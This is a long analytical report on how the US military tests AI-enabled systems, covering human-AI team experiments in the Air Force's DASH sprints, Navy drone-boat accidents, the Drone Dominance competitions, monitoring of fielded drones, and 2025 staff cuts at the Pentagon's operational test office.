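In DASH 1 an "assessment team" measured speed and accuracy, and in DASH 2 the Air Force Research Laboratory's 711th Human Performance Wing collected data on performance, workload and teamwork. In DASH 3 the Air Force judged the plans. It is not clear from the public accounts whether the judges knew which plans came from software. Judges should not know, because a judge who expects software to overlook the weather will look harder for that mistake in its plans.

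Suppliers took a large part in the experiments, though they do not appear to have scored anything. Their developers watched the crews, built tools to suit them and changed the tools in response to their comments. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* reports that in the July 2026 sprint, laboratory software measured each run as it happened and showed the results to suppliers and operators. This is a quick way to improve a prototype, but for a final comparison the suppliers should freeze their software and not see the problems or scores beforehand. The Air Force squadron that wrote the scenarios also entered its own software team, so a separate organisation would be a better judge.

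The 2026 experiments have involved more complicated tasks, but few performance figures have been reported. In May the Air Force linked three tools from different suppliers in an event called MASH, in which operators were to act as "expert evaluators" with the developers sitting behind them. In *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026), a captain said his team had needed up to an hour for one tasking a week earlier and could now do five or six in that time, though the week's practice may account for some of the improvement. Ohlund still described the analysis as "ongoing" in DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026), and Henley's account of the July sprint contains no performance figures.

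### People alone, AI alone and both together

To separate the crew's contribution from the tool's, a test needs three conditions: crews solving problems without the tool, the tool solving them without a crew, and crews solving them with the tool. The Defense Innovation Unit has requested the same three conditions for its evaluation harness. In each condition, judges score only the plan that would go to the commander. Scoring every option would reward a tool for producing many options, even if the crew then chose a bad one.

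Comparing the team with people alone shows whether the tool is worth having, and comparing it with AI alone shows whether the people add anything. *Human-centred Test and Evaluation of Military AI* (Helmer, Boardman and colleagues, 2024) explains that the second comparison matters because many military systems rest on the assumption that a person will fix the machine's errors, which testers don't generally check effectively. It adds that testers also tend to overlook cases where a person rejects the machine's correct choice.

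Both effects fit into a short formula. If *r* is the share of the tool's recommendations that are right, *o* the share of right ones that the crew wrongly overrules, and *c* the share of wrong ones that it catches and corrects, then

team success = *r* × (1 − *o*) + (1 − *r*) × *c*.

Helmer and colleagues suggest that a tool with 95% reliability may do worse in use than one with 90% if people struggle to correct it. With invented figures for the crews, that could look like this:

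| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations that are right | 95% | 90% |
| Right ones overruled | 3% | 1% |
| Wrong ones caught and corrected | 10% | 60% |
| Team success | 93% | 95% |

Tool A performs slightly worse with its crew than alone. At 95% reliability, it makes 19 right recommendations for every wrong one, so a crew that overrules 2% of the right ones must correct 38% of the wrong ones to match the tool alone. As tools improve, supervisors find it harder to improve the average result. A supervisor may still be worth having if the tool's few remaining errors are disastrous, so testers should weight errors by their consequences.

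### Workload, awareness and trust

Mission outcome is the most important measure, but it doesn't explain why a team failed. The Pentagon's AI office, CDAO, has a framework of 13 human-factors concepts to help testers find out. CDAO defines the purpose of such testing as judging whether an AI tool helps people observe and orient to their environment, make informed decisions and carry out their missions. The framework emphasises users' trust and cognitive load, and the AI's transparency.

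**Workload** is the mental effort a task demands. Testers usually ask operators to rate it on a questionnaire such as NASA's Task Load Index, which includes time pressure, effort and frustration. They can also give operators a small second task, such as answering radio calls, and time the replies. Too low a workload can be a problem too, because a bored operator may stop paying attention. DASH 2 collected workload data, but Henley's account gives no figures.

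**Situation awareness** has three levels: perceiving what is there, understanding what it means, and projecting what will happen next. In a simulator, testers can pause the battle, blank the screens and ask the crew where the nearest tanker is, which aircraft is short of fuel and where that aircraft will be in five minutes. A crew that approves good plans but can't answer these questions will struggle when the tool fails.

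**Calibrated trust** means relying on the system when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. The shares *o* and *c* measure this directly, while a questionnaire measures only how much trust people feel. Henley counts the operators' growing trust in the tools during DASH 3 as progress, but it is progress only if the tools were reliable enough to justify it. One lieutenant described some of the outputs as "about 80% solutions" that gave her a good start. That attitude is sensible if she will finish the plan herself, but it would be dangerous if the tool's next version produced plans that looked complete and she stopped looking for the other 20%.

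Testers have to plant errors to measure *c*, because a tool that is right 97% of the time makes only about three mistakes in 100 problems. The planted errors should be rare and should resemble the tool's real ones, like the infrared weapon in cloud. If every third recommendation is wrong, the crew will check everything far more carefully than it would in service.

### What happened to the Patriot crews

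During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The Patriot software had classified both aircraft as missiles. Soldiers were supervising the weapon and had the authority to stop it.

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who studied Patriot for the US Army, explained in *Patriot Wars* (2017) why that authority had not been enough. Automation had turned the crews from operators into monitors, and people are bad at monitoring a machine that is nearly always right. Their training had taught them procedures but not the expertise to recognise when the software was wrong, and the Army had encouraged them to trust it. With seconds to decide and little independent information, many crews would have followed the display's recommendation.

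Patriot crews had far less time than a planning staff, so the failure rate of one can't be used to estimate the other's, but the cause is relevant to both. Officers can exercise judgement only if they have time, information from outside the tool, and enough practice at the job to form an opinion. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, Major General Luke Cropsey, who runs the Air Force's command-and-control programmes, favours starting with narrow uses in which people still have a good intuition of what the answer should look like. Officers may lose that intuition after a few years of letting software write the plans, so testers will have to check crews trained with the tool as well as those who learned the work without it.

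People can also trust AI too little. The War Zone describes a DARPA test in which a pilot switched off an AI assistant before it could help, because he was convinced that it would endanger him.

### How many trials a team test needs

Suppose crews succeed on 60% of problems without a tool, and the Air Force wants to know whether the tool raises this to 75%. Testers commonly accept a 5% risk of finding a difference that doesn't exist and want an 80% chance (the power) of finding one that does. With separate crews in each group, the number of independent trials per group is

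*n* = [1.96 × √(2*p*(1 − *p*)) + 0.84 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²,

where *p*₁ is 0.60, *p*₂ is 0.75 and *p* is their average, 0.675. The result is about 152 per group, or 304 trials with people. The AI-alone group adds little cost because it needs no crews.

Few exercises run close to that many trials. With 20 trials per group, testers would have the same chance of detecting an improvement only if the tool raised success from 60% to about 96%. By the same formula, detecting a gap as wide as 48% to 97% takes only about a dozen trials per group, so the main doubts about DASH 3 are about whether the comparison was fair, not whether the gap arose by chance.

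Results from the same crew are not independent, because a strong crew does well on most problems and a weak one does badly. If eight crews each attempt 20 problems and the correlation within a crew is 0.1, the 160 results carry about as much information as 55 independent ones. Helmer and colleagues expect tens of participants at best for most systems. They also say that no validated way of modelling human users exists yet, so simulation can't make up the shortfall.

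Repeated measures help with this problem because each crew works both with and without the tool, so differences in skill between crews largely cancel out. Suppose testers match the test problems in pairs, and a crew gets the same result on both problems in a pair 75% of the time. Then 85 pairs, or 170 runs, are enough to detect the rise from 60% to 75%, which is 44% fewer runs than without pairing. If the two results in a pair were unrelated, pairing would not reduce the number of runs needed.

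The order of the runs needs care. In DASH 1 every battle manager worked without the tools first, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. Testers can balance this by dividing the crews into four groups:

| Crews | First session | Second session |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Problem set A, without tool | Problem set B, with tool |
| Group 2 | Problem set A, with tool | Problem set B, without tool |
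| Group 3 | Problem set B, without tool | Problem set A, with tool |
| Group 4 | Problem set B, with tool | Problem set A, without tool |

Practice and any difference in difficulty then affect both conditions equally. Crews that start with the tool may still learn tricks from it that they use later without it. Testers can look for this by comparing only the first sessions, though with much less statistical power.

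### Agreed measures and a possible standard test

How to measure the team itself is less settled than how to measure mission success, decision time and errors. In its 2025 guidebook on autonomous systems, the Department of Defense says that evaluating teaming takes more than questionnaires about users' opinions, and that validating measures of awareness and trust will require significant investment. That guidebook excludes decision aids like the DASH tools, but the department's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) also tells testers to examine calibrated trust and human-machine teaming.

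Even the aim of human-centred testing is open to dispute. Helmer and colleagues presented their approach at an international meeting in Seoul in September 2024 and asked the audience what the term meant. Most agreed that it includes testing AI with its operators in the intended conditions. More people rejected than accepted the idea that it includes measuring human performance, though it is hard to see how anyone could test an operator and a tool together without measuring the operator. Only about a fifth of the audience worked mainly in testing, so the vote reflects the views of policy specialists and lawyers more than those of testers.

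A working group of the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES) has been preparing an outline of a standard for testing human-AI systems, with sections on the conditions of use and on classes of human-AI error, according to HFES's *Proposed Standard*. The standard would be guidance for industry, and the Pentagon would have to adopt it or write its own version.

A workable team test can be small. Twelve crews could each attempt eight matched pairs of problems, giving 96 pairs, more than the required 85. Each crew would also complete two extra runs with one planted error each, which testers would score separately. At 20 minutes a run, each crew would need six hours plus training, and the test would fit into a two-week sprint. Twelve crews would be too few if the tool helped some far more than others, and 24 planted errors would measure the share that crews catch only to within about 20 percentage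 points either way. Testers could narrow that margin by reusing the same types of planted error in later exercises and combining the results.

The Air Force has shown that it can compare crews with and without AI. The full three-condition test with planted errors is still a proposal for DASH, but it requires no new technology. It could be routine for command tools by 2029 to 2031 if programmes reserve enough trained crews. Validated scores for awareness and trust will probably take longer, because researchers must first show that a good score predicts good decisions in a real operation. Frequent updates will make any version of the test harder to sustain. Michael Boardman of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, one of Helmer's co-authors, argues that systems must be retested whenever the context of use changes, possibly at short notice and in the theatre of operations. A unit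 there could hardly spare twelve crews, but it could give two crews a handful of saved problems and compare their results with those from the original test.

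## Drone boats and drone competitions: testing during rapid fielding

The tools in the Air Force's decision experiments were prototypes, so a bad result did little harm. Elsewhere, the Pentagon buys drones while still testing them, so a fault found in a trial may affect hundreds already on order.

### The Navy's accidents off California

In July 2025, an uncrewed boat stalled during a US Navy test off California. While officials tried to fix a software fault, a second uncrewed boat hit it on the starboard side, vaulted over its deck and crashed back into the water. Reuters obtained videos of the collision and identified the makers as Saronic and BlackSea Technologies, two rival American companies. The moving boat approached at high speed and hit a wave just before the impact, according to The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025).

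Weeks earlier, a support boat was towing another BlackSea vessel when the vessel suddenly accelerated. The support boat capsized, throwing its captain into the water. Rescuers reached the captain, who declined medical attention.

One unnamed person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents came from a mix of software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and outside autonomy software. The Navy, Saronic and BlackSea declined to comment. Two other people said the Defense Innovation Unit had indefinitely paused a nearly $20 million contract with L3Harris, which supplied some of the control software. The pause doesn't prove L3Harris was at fault, and the company said it stood behind the safety of its product. By then the Navy had committed at least $160 million to BlackSea, which was building dozens of boats a month.

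If the unnamed source is right, fairly cheap tests might have exposed the faults. For the stalled boat, engineers could have connected the outside software to the boat's real controller on shore, with simulated engines, and delayed, dropped and repeated messages between the software and the controller. If valid commands stopped arriving, the boat should have switched to a known behaviour, such as holding its position and warning nearby vessels. Each company could have tested its own product thoroughly and still missed a fault in the connection between the products.

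Testers could have run the boat that hit it towards an inflatable target that stops without warning, at increasing speeds. If a message arrives two seconds late, a boat moving at 15 m/s (about 29 knots) travels 30 metres in that time, so a trial at walking pace might not reveal a problem. It isn't clear whether the real boat had any collision avoidance switched on.

The towing accident would have been the easiest to test for in advance. With the boat tied to a dock and its propulsion disengaged, a tester could send throttle commands and check that towing mode blocks them all. A table of possible transitions between operating states would show whether the software could switch from "under tow" to "under way" without confirmation from someone on the spot. A physical switch that disconnects the engine would protect the towing crew even if the software failed.

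### How the drone competitions work

The Pentagon has made competition the main test in Drone Dominance, a plan to spend about $1 billion on more than 200,000 small attack drones. Each of the four phases begins with a contest called a Gauntlet, in which military operators fly the drones, according to the Drone Dominance Program. The operator steers using the view from the drone's camera, and the drone destroys itself when it hits the target. Some models fly the last stretch themselves towards a target the operator has chosen, which makes them semi-autonomous under the directive.

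| | Gauntlet I | Gauntlet II |
|---|---|---|
| Place and date | Fort Benning, Georgia, February–March 2026 | Fort Carson, Colorado, August–September 2026 |
| Companies | About 25 | 19, after a qualifier with 49 |
| Sorties | About 800 | 1,858 |
| Operators' training | About two hours | Four days planned |
| Tasks | Strike at 10 km, urban attack by day and night, optional live warheads | Strike from 15 km, attack at close quarters, parts of both repeated at night |
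| Jamming | Left for the next round | Separate lanes with counter-drone systems |

In the first contest, the score out of 100 combined the two kinds of strike, the operators' opinions and an estimate of how many drones the company could make, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Gauntlet Phase 1*. Travis Metz, who led the programme, said in a webinar that about 60 soldiers and marines flew unfamiliar drones and answered questions after each mission, according to Zoldi's *Fly, Rinse, Repeat*. He said the answer to "Would you take this drone to battle?" correlated with all the other data. This may be because soldiers are good judges of drones, or because an operator who likes a drone also rates it highly on every other question, so testers should check how well this answer predicts measured hits.

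The second contest also tested delivery. Companies had about five weeks to supply 120 drones with weapon payloads, according to ExecutiveGov's *Drone Dominance Program Selects Top 5 for 60,000-Drone Order*. Late or incomplete deliveries meant disqualification under the rules described in Inside Unmanned Systems' *Gauntlet II*. This requirement is useful because it tests manufacturing, which a conventional flight trial does not.

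Skycutter, a British company working with the Ukrainian maker Skyfall, won the first contest with 99.3 points, followed by the American company Neros with 87.5. Perennial Autonomy won the long-range part of the second contest, and Neros won the close-quarters part. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program* that the two leaderboards name nine companies, from which the Pentagon plans to buy about 60,000 drones. Companies that rank higher get larger orders. Neros got an order for 14,000 drones and Perennial one for 8,000, according to Military Times' *Neros, Perennial Autonomy lead in Pentagon's drone competition* (2026).

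### What a ranking leaves unmeasured

Programme officials accurately described the first leaderboard as a "snapshot" of how the invited companies did on these missions, and said it did not identify the best drones in the industry (DefenseScoop's *British company tops leaderboard for Pentagon's Drone Dominance Program* (2026)). Skycutter's score of 99.3 can't be its success rate, because the company came second in urban strike and third with the operators.

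Small differences in score probably mean little. Six of the 11 companies that won orders in the first contest scored between 70 and 73. If the competitors shared about 800 sorties equally, each flew around 32. Two drones with the same 70% chance of success on each sortie would show success rates at least 12 points apart about a third of the time if each flew 32 sorties. Yet the company with 72.9 points received an order for 2,000 drones and the one with 70.1 received an order for 1,600.

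The 23 drone models in the second contest flew an average of about 81 sorties each. Even if one model had flown 81 sorties without a failure, testers could conclude with 95% confidence only that its failure rate was below about 3.6%. A manufacturing fault in one drone in a hundred would have a 44% chance of not appearing in 81 sorties, and would affect 80 drones in an order of 8,000.

The Defense Innovation Unit reported that all 11 long-range models reached 15 km in the second contest, whereas only 24% of drones had reached 10 km in the first. The drones may have improved, but the two figures seem to count different things. If 24% was the share of individual flights that reached 10 km, and 11 models with that same success rate each had ten attempts, there would be a 48% chance that every model reached 10 km at least once. The second group had also passed a qualifier, and its operators were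 due to have far more training. At Fort Benning, pine trees weakened the radio signals. A fair comparison would require flying some of the old drones again on the new course.

Jamming affects the ranking as well as the scores. Skycutter's winning drone trailed a fibre-optic cable that connected it to the operator, so jammers couldn't break the link. Several of the best drones at Fort Benning used such cables, and a course with more obstacles to snag them might have favoured other designs.

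Phantom Defense, a Ukrainian company, was one of three that supplied the opposition for the second contest. Channel 24's *Українська РЕБ глушила дрони на військовій базі США* reports that the company's jammers suppressed drones, but that the company did not publish the number of drones or their models, and that the trials recreated only some of the conditions of combat. Lieutenant Colonel Leo Burkardt, who represented the programme's testers at an industry meeting, said that limits on radio emissions restrict realistic jamming at both government and commercial ranges, a problem for which the programme had no quick solution.

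The contest also tests early examples of a drone, and later ones may differ. *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners* (Roblin, 2026) reports that by 25 August the makers had delivered 13,440 of the 22,320 drones ordered after the first contest, and only three of the 11 companies had finished. Roblin blames a shortage of parts from outside China. A company that changes its motor supplier to meet a deadline is delivering a different drone from the one tested. At the programme's target price of $5,500 for a long-range drone, flying 59 drones from a delivered batch would cost about $325,000, or 0.7% of an order for 8,000. That seems a reasonable price to find out whether the batch matches the drones that won.

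### How Ukraine learns from combat

Ukraine uses far more small drones than any range could test. Its government collects performance data partly through a points scheme. Drone units upload video of their strikes, officials check it, and the units earn points that they can exchange for new equipment. Since July 2025, Ukraine's defence-technology organisation Brave1 has also invited foreign makers to send products for trial at the front. The makers train the troops online and receive reports on how the equipment performed.

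Some companies in the American contests already work this way. Neros delivered its first prototypes to Ukraine in September 2023 and has revised its drone using feedback from the front. Renegade UxS, a Danish start-up, changes its design within days of hearing from operators, according to Inside Unmanned Systems. The American programme is meant to work at the same speed. Testimony published by the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) describes winning companies working with frontline testing units in weekly or monthly cycles.

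Combat experience did not guarantee a good rank. Renegade had delivered 10,000 drones to Ukraine by February 2026, but neither it nor Ukrainian Defense Drones made the leaderboards in the second contest, and Skycutter fell to fourth in long-range strike. The ranks alone don't explain these results. The contest may have missed qualities that matter in war, the drones may do well in Ukraine because expert pilots fly them, or they may have performed worse after their makers replaced Chinese parts.

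### Project Agincourt

The Pentagon now intends to use combat results in its buying decisions. On 30 September 2026 the Secretary of Defense, Pete Hegseth, created Project Agincourt to speed up the adoption of autonomous systems and prepare a new Autonomous Warfare Command. Its leaders, Owen West and Max Strasiser, wrote in a letter of 19 October, quoted by MeriTalk, "Competitions, exercises and combat performance will determine which systems scale, and which are cut." The letter did not include a start date for operational testing.

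West and Strasiser want the command to reach initial capability by 1 October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). Senator Joni Ernst said at a Senate hearing in May that the department's request for its autonomous warfare group would rise from $225 million in fiscal 2026 to $55 billion in 2027, The Cipher Brief reported.

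Who would judge the evidence is still unsettled. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* expects West's office to handle developmental testing and a joint task force to handle operational testing. A Senate bill would instead create a robotics command with its own authority over operational tests.

Exercises vary widely in what they can prove. In an Army Research Laboratory study, 13 soldiers spent two weeks in simulation running a mixed formation of crewed and robotic vehicles and aircraft against human-controlled opponents. The soldiers adapted quickly, and their workload stayed stable as the missions became more complex. But as Military Times' *How autonomous weapons are changing the way brigades fight* (2026) points out, the study did not show that a real brigade could manoeuvre with such machines. An official who reads only "successful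 exercise" could easily miss that difference.

### What testers can learn from use

The case for learning by use is strong where failures do little harm. A real enemy tries things that no test team thought of, which addresses a long-standing complaint about range trials. Using large numbers of drones also exposes rare faults. Suppose one drone in 1,000 turns back towards its operator. In 81 trial sorties, testers would have about an 8% chance of seeing this. Troops who launched 1,000 drones a week would have a 95% chance of seeing it within three weeks, and the maker could send a correction soon after.

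Speed matters because requirements change quickly. According to Burkardt, battlefield feedback changes them every 45 days. The Gauntlets are about six months apart, so requirements could change four times between one contest and the next.

Old feedback is unreliable because conditions at the front change, which is also why quick feedback is valuable. A drone that hit 60% of its targets in March may hit 20% in May because the enemy has found its radio frequency. A rival model sent to the front in May would have poor figures for the same reason. Results also depend on which targets units choose for each drone and on who flies it, since the best pilots may get the best equipment. Assigning two models at random to similar units in the same weeks would make the comparison much fairer and would cost almost nothing.

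Testers also need ground truth, an independent record of what happened. At an Army trial in Virginia in May 2026, 17 companies reported what their counter-drone systems had detected, and government experts compared the reports with the drones' real flight paths (C5ISR Center's *Army-Industry Collaboration Advances Counter-UAS Technology*). In combat, a drone's video usually ends at or before impact, so it may not show the maker whether the drone was lost to jamming, gunfire or a faulty solder joint, which the maker needs to know.

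Selective reporting can make the worse of two drones look better. Suppose a unit launches 100 drones and 40 hit. It reports 36 of the hits but only 18 of the 60 misses, perhaps because nobody earns points for a miss, so its reported hit rate is 67% (36 of 54). Another unit with a better drone hits with 50 out of 100, reports everything and appears to be doing worse, at 50%. If stock records showed that the first unit had used 100 drones, an official could work out that 46 outcomes were missing and that the true hit rate was between 36% and 82%. Companies also have an incentive to publicise their hits.

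The most serious objection is that faults can do harm before anyone discovers them. Suppose one drone in 500 attacks something its operator did not select, and commanders withdraw that type of drone after two confirmed cases. On average, troops will launch 1,000 drones before the withdrawal. If they recognise only half the cases, the average rises to 2,000 launches and four wrong attacks. Burkardt said the programme was "happy to get the 60 percent solution" and work out the rest later. That is sensible for range or battery life, where a failure usually loses one cheap drone. For faults that could kill friendly troops or civilians, testers need evidence before fielding, and combat data should only add to it.

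### Monitoring systems in service

Directive 3000.09 already requires the services to monitor fielded weapons. This is difficult for a drone that destroys itself in use, because its onboard records are destroyed too.

The ground station therefore has to keep the log. For each launch, it could save the drone's serial number and software version, the target the operator selected, the link strength and the drone's mode. The drone could also send a short summary every second, so that a recent record survives a sudden loss. Every launch needs an entry, even if nothing comes back, because missing outcomes are otherwise easy to overlook.

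Somebody then has to decide in advance what counts as a problem. For ordinary failures, the threshold can be statistical. If a model normally fails on 10% of launches and troops launch 200 a week, they should expect about 20 failures a week. An alarm set at 30 failures a week would go off by chance in fewer than 2% of weeks. It would catch a doubling of the failure rate in about 97% of weeks. But it would catch a rise to 12% in only about one week in eight, so detecting small increases takes several weeks of data. Dangerous events should prompt action without waiting for statistics. The following rules would be a reasonable start.

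| Event | Threshold | First response |
|---|---|---|
| Lost link, early crash or missed target | 30 in 200 launches | Investigate and keep flying |
| Unexpected movement near friendly troops | One confirmed case | Suspend that software version |
| Attack on something the operator did not select | One credible report | Turn off automatic guidance and fly by hand |

Reports also need to reach someone who doesn't depend on the programme's success. The boat collision became public only because people gave videos to journalists. The OECD's *US Navy's Autonomous Drone Fleet Faces AI Failures and Accidents During Testing* (2025), an entry in an international monitor of AI incidents, shows how little a public database can add when it depends on press reports. Its AI-generated summary attributes the problems to software glitches and leaves out the human error that Reuters' source had mentioned. To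 prevent another collision, an engineer would need the message logs from both boats.

A better model is a format that several organisations share. At Project Flytrap 5.0, a 2026 exercise in Lithuania, testers applied common standards to counter-drone systems for the first time and made the data available to all the American services. The Department of War's *Joint Interagency Task Force Enables Standardized Counter-UAS Assessment* (2026) describes how a team collected instrument measurements as well as soldiers' opinions. Testers could use a similar arrangement for attack drones.

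Finally, a named officer must have the authority to restrict or recall a system, by software version and production batch, without waiting for the company to agree. The restriction should be as narrow as the evidence allows, because losing all their drones in the middle of a battle may put troops in more danger. Having fewer suppliers and models would make training and repairs easier, but a single fault could then ground a large part of the force. Neros's order makes up nearly a quarter of the planned 60,000 drones, and Metz expects the market eventually to shrink to three or four large producers.

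Competitions of this kind are already in use, as is the exchange between makers and frontline units in Ukraine. Monitoring the drones the Pentagon is now buying, with fixed thresholds and a power to recall them, is still a proposal. The Drone Dominance contests should end in autumn 2027, but Metz wants to use the same method for ground robots and boats, so rapid contests are likely to be routine between 2029 and 2031. Monitoring could also be routine by then if the Pentagon requires launch logs and version numbers in its contracts, starting with the third Gauntlet in spring 2027. Adding that requirement after it has issued 200,000 drones would be much harder.

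## The Pentagon's test offices: staff, independence and AI assistance

Withdrawing a faulty drone may depend on someone with no stake in the programme who can say openly that it doesn't work. In the Pentagon, that is mainly the job of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E, an abbreviation also used for the director's office). The office's manual on operational testing of AI took effect in December 2024. Less than six months later, the office began to lose most of its civilian posts.

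### Who tests what

DOT&E mainly oversees tests that other organisations run. Those organisations differ in how closely they are tied to the people who want the weapon.

| Organisation | Main work | Whom it answers to |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor and programme office | Finding and fixing faults during development | The company and the programme, which both need the weapon to succeed |
| Service test agencies | Running operational tests with typical users | The service that wants the weapon |
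| Developmental test office | Assessing technical risk for senior officials | Under Secretary for Research and Engineering |
| Test Resource Management Center | Looking after test ranges and equipment | The same Under Secretary |
| CDAO, the Pentagon's AI office | AI policy, tools and training | The same Under Secretary, since August 2025 |
| DOT&E | Overseeing operational and live fire tests | The Secretary of Defense and Congress |

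All of these offices could take part in testing an uncrewed jet. Its maker and the programme office fly it first, on ranges that the resource centre helps to maintain, and may use CDAO's tools to check the vision software. The Air Force's test agency then tries it with ordinary crews. HigherGov's *Initial Operational Test & Evaluation* describes these tests as essential to deciding whether to build more than the first small batches. If the jet is on DOT&E's oversight list, the director's staff judge the Air Force's testing and report on whether the jet works.

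In 2011 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal departments for Congress, reported that one official ran both the developmental test office and the range centre. CDAO used to report to the Deputy Secretary, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2026. Emil Michael, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, is now responsible both for speeding AI into service and for much of the advice on whether it works. Having these offices under one official may bring testers in earlier. But DOT&E is the only organisation in the table that can take an unwelcome result to Congress without going through Michael or the service that wants the weapon.

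Congress created DOT&E in 1983 for this reason, after scandals that included malfunctioning M16 rifles in Vietnam and the failed tests of the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun. The Senate voted 91 to 5 in favor. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross recalled this history in an August 2026 letter to the Secretary of Defense (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026).

### The 2025 cuts

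On 27 May 2025 the Secretary of Defense, Pete Hegseth, ordered DOT&E to drop any work that was redundant or not required by law. According to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), he cut its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30, abolished all but one of its senior executive posts and ended contractor support within seven days.

Accounts of the cut differ because they count different things. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) notes that only 106 of the 126 posts were filled. Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office* (2025) puts the cut at about half instead of three-quarters because it starts from 94 employees and counts 15 service members among those who would remain.

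Thirty was also the lowest figure. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) gives the number of authorised civilian posts in each part of the office.

| Area | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
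| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total of these posts | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The posts listed for May 2025 add up to 89, and the other 37 may have belonged to two directorates that the reorganisation abolished. One handled strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies, so its loss matters more for AI. Cyber testing has almost recovered, but in January air warfare had six of its 14 posts and land warfare had five of its 19. Those two areas presumably cover uncrewed jets and ground robots.

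### How many programmes the office still oversees

Press reports often say that DOT&E's list of programmes fell from 251 to 152. These figures are correct for programmes marked for operational testing, according to POGO's *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*, from the Project On Government Oversight, a Washington watchdog group. GAO counts every programme on the list and gives 265 for fiscal 2024 and 173 for fiscal 2025. (Breaking Defense treats 173 as the number before the removals, which GAO's yearly figures contradict.)

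Some of the fall was harmless, because DOT&E removed programmes that had finished testing, merged or ended. It removed others because it judged that they no longer needed oversight. POGO's *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk* objects in particular to the loss of operational test oversight for the Next Generation Squad Weapon, which includes a new Army rifle. Dropping this programme is awkward because an earlier Army rifle, the M16, played a part in DOT&E's history.

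The shorter list did not make up for the smaller staff. Before the cuts there were about 2.1 programmes for every authorised civilian post (265 / 126). There were 5.8 when staffing was lowest, and 3.8 with 45 posts. To restore the old ratio with 45 posts, DOT&E would have to cut its list to about 95 programmes. These ratios are rough because they leave out service members and include administrative posts.

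DOT&E oversees few of the Pentagon's fastest-moving programmes. In February 2026 it was overseeing only 15 of about 110 efforts on the middle tier of acquisition, a streamlined route for fielding new equipment quickly, although Congress had given it $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more of them. DOT&E's action officers, who assess individual programmes, told GAO that the services could use this route to avoid operational and live fire tests. Autonomous systems would be obvious candidates for it, because their buyers usually want them quickly.

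### Hegseth's case and the replies

Hegseth said that an internal review had found redundant work that slowed weapons deliveries, and that the changes would save $300 million a year. He made the broader argument in a November 2025 speech: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." In other words, a weapon that arrives late can't help troops who need it now, so the Pentagon should tolerate more failures in acquisition. This argument has some merit, and the services still run their own operational tests. Former officials told Defense One that the cut might weaken DOT&E's second opinions without affecting safety.

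Like the case for learning from combat, the argument is weakest for faults that do harm before anyone discovers them, such as one that appears only under enemy jamming. Action officers told GAO about a loss of expertise in fields including electronic warfare, and said they had more programmes to cover, sometimes in fields they did not know. GAO concluded that this raises the risk of weapons reaching troops with undocumented shortfalls. It did not identify any such case, and it found that the changes had streamlined some processes.

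The saving is small compared with the spending that DOT&E helps to check. The Pentagon requested $413.1 billion for procurement in fiscal 2027, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026). If weaker oversight raised the cost of that equipment by 0.1%, the extra $413 million would exceed the annual saving of $300 million. Warren and Norcross asked for the analysis behind that figure. By May 2026 the Pentagon had missed Congress's deadline for a report on how the reorganisation affected testing.

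Independence also requires access to data, because without it an official has to rely on the programme's own account of a test. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit research organisation, manages the department's raw test data under contract. When Hegseth's order stopped that work, DOT&E's staff lost access to the data for about two months, while they were taking over programmes from colleagues who had left. They also lost secure rooms for classified work.

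Rank affects independence too. DOT&E's deputy directors used to be senior executives, roughly equal in rank to two-star generals. Their replacements hold the highest civil service grade below senior executive, and at first they also kept their old jobs. A general who wants a weapon approved can ignore them more easily. Amy Henninger, the director, told GAO that she was trying to make these positions supervisory.

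### Test reports behind an access card

On 30 July 2026 Henninger restricted access to 25 years of DOT&E's unclassified annual reports, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026). Readers now need a Common Access Card, which the Pentagon issues after an FBI background check. The department said adversaries could use AI to combine scattered facts from the reports into detailed profiles of American weaknesses.

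This concern is plausible, because a language model could read all 25 reports in minutes and list every weakness they mention in, for example, naval radars. But foreign governments have had years to copy the old reports, and POGO (2026) has put an archive of them online. Closing the website therefore protects little of what DOT&E had already published. The Pentagon has a better case for withholding details from future reports, although DOT&E could already put the most sensitive findings in a classified version.

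Warren called the decision "a dangerous reversal" because Henninger had promised at her confirmation hearing to inform the public as fully as possible. Warren and Norcross point out that when DOT&E restricts a report, the law requires it to give Congress a version that needs no restrictions. The office must also by law publish its annual reports online, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026).

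Earlier officials tried similar restrictions. The Pentagon briefly took the reports offline after the September 2001 attacks but still gave printed copies to news organisations. The Biden administration tried to impose controls that would have stopped their publication, then gave way to public pressure, according to the news site Lebanon 24, citing an article in the magazine Responsible Statecraft.

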